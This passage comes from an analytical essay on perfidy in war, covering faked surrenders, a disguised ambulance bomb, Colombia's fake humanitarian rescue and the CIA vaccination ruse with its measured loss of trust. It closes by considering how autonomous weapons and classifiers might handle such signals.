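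Videos from Makiivka, in eastern Ukraine, are harder to interpret. In November 2022, Russian soldiers came out of a building one by one and lay down in front of Ukrainian troops, until a last man emerged and opened fire. Later footage shows the bodies of at least ten Russians, but none of the videos show how the men on the ground died. Russia accused Ukraine of executing prisoners, and Ukraine said the surrender was faked. Even if the last man meant to deceive, the others may have surrendered sincerely, and his act did not cancel their protection. Ukraine kept running a hotline through which Russian soldiers could arrange to surrender in advance, which gives both sides more assurance than an unplanned surrender. The incident therefore didn't end surrender on that front, though it may have made individual soldiers less willing to accept it.

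A bombing in Kabul on 27 January 2018 is the closest match to the truck full of explosives with a painted cross. A Taliban attacker drove an ambulance packed with explosives through one police checkpoint, reportedly by claiming to be taking a patient to hospital, and set it off at the next. About 100 people died. A search at the first checkpoint might have stopped him, but such searches would also delay real patients. Nobody appears to have tracked whether the police later stopped or fired on more real ambulances.

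In Operation Jaque, on 2 July 2008, Colombian forces faked a humanitarian mission to rescue 15 hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt, from FARC guerrillas, and killed no one. Dehn recounts in *Permissible Perfidy* how commandos and intelligence agents arrived in a white helicopter with a fake television crew. They posed as an invented aid organisation, modelled on a real one that had helped with earlier hostage releases. The guerrillas handed over the captives, and once the helicopter was in the air, the team overpowered two guerrillas, including the commander who had held the hostages.

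At least one Colombian soldier also wore the ICRC's emblem. President Álvaro Uribe apologised and said nobody had authorised it, but later reports suggested the misuse was deliberate and officially approved. The ICRC objected to the use of its emblem but not to the invented charity. Most of the world applauded the operation. Dehn thinks the disguise would have been a lawful ruse if the team had only rescued the hostages, but that using it to capture the two guerrillas appears to meet every element of perfidy. He warns that accepting such operations puts real aid organisations at greater risk. This is reasonable, since the trick worked only because guerrillas had learned to trust real missions. However, he doesn't measure any later harm to aid workers.

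### A measured loss of trust in Pakistan

The closest measurement of what happens after such a betrayal comes from public health. The CIA used a vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. When this became public in July 2011, the Taliban used it in propaganda against vaccines and vaccinators.

The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann studied the effect in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022). They expected the news and the propaganda to matter more in districts where Islamist parties had stronger support. They therefore measured how vaccination rates changed between older children and those young enough for the news to affect their vaccinations, and compared that change across districts with stronger and weaker support. This removes trends that affected the whole country. Vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each additional standard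 deviation (a measure of how much districts typically differ) of support for those parties.

This is much better evidence than a general's impression of his troops' morale. But the estimate can't separate the effect of the CIA's deception from the effect of the Taliban's use of it, and it assumes that vaccination would otherwise have changed in the same way in both kinds of district. The children who missed their vaccines had no part in the deception, just as real medics have no part in an enemy's use of a fake ambulance.

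But the study measured patients' trust in health workers, and hardening concerns attackers' trust in emblems. A Pakistani parent who lost trust could refuse the vaccine, while a soldier who distrusts an ambulance is still restrained by orders and the law, but may die if he trusts a fake. The restraints could make the effect on soldiers smaller than in Pakistan, and the danger could make it larger, so nobody can apply the 12% to 20% figure to a battlefield.

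### Suspicion and its rivals

The argument that fakes erode trust depends on three events in sequence: an enemy faked protection, this made soldiers suspicious, and their suspicion led them to kill someone whose signal was genuine. None of the three main cases has good evidence for all three. Near Najaf, the fake is certain and recent, but a late warning and the driver's failure to stop could explain the deaths almost as well as suspicion does. In Shejaiya, the soldier's suspicion is well documented, but the earlier tricks are known only in general terms and involved other signals. Near Rafah, the evidence for both the earlier fakes and the soldiers' state of mind comes mainly from an army that had already retracted part of its story.

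Shejaiya is the most persuasive of them because the victims were Israelis. The army had been trying to bring hostages home, so a wish to kill them isn't a credible explanation, and investigators had little reason to invent an excuse for the deaths of people they mourned. The case is weaker evidence of how the soldiers would have treated men with a white flag whom they had correctly identified as Palestinians. Contempt for the other side, or a habit of shooting first in an area where they expected no civilians, could also have contributed to the shooting.

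Deliberate attacks are a separate case. If the soldiers near Rafah knew they were shooting medics, they claimed suspicion only afterwards. Believing that the enemy abuses ambulances could still have made it easier for them to justify the attack to themselves or their superiors. To find out whether soldiers really suspected a trick or knew they were shooting medics, commanders need evidence that doesn't depend on the shooters, such as the medic's phone.

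### What a machine would share with these soldiers

The taxi bomb would not have frightened a robot sentry. With a working data link, it would also have received the order that two soldiers in Shejaiya could not hear over a tank's engine. Halevi's instruction to check before firing suits a machine because, as Arkin argued, a machine can risk waiting.

If the IDF is right that flashing lights are faint on night-vision equipment, a classifier using the same images would have trouble detecting them too. Designers could test for this before deployment by filming real ambulances at night, with their lights on, through the weapon's cameras.

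The mistake about the rescue convoy could spread further through software than it did among the soldiers. If a system records the first vehicle as a Hamas vehicle, every connected drone may use that label as fact when assessing who comes to help. Engineers can keep the original uncertainty attached to the label and require new evidence about each arrival. Software could also have helped in Shejaiya by linking the cries, the drone's pictures of the signs and the three men, but only if someone had designed it to check whether the signs might be genuine.

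Captain Johnson changed his mind when he heard why the family with white flags was on the road. A camera-based classifier can't use such an explanation unless its designers let a person or another system reopen the decision. A machine's obedience also helps only if its orders are good. A machine that followed Halevi's rule would have paused before shooting the hostages, but one that followed the American rules of 2003 might have fired on the Toyota, as those rules allowed.
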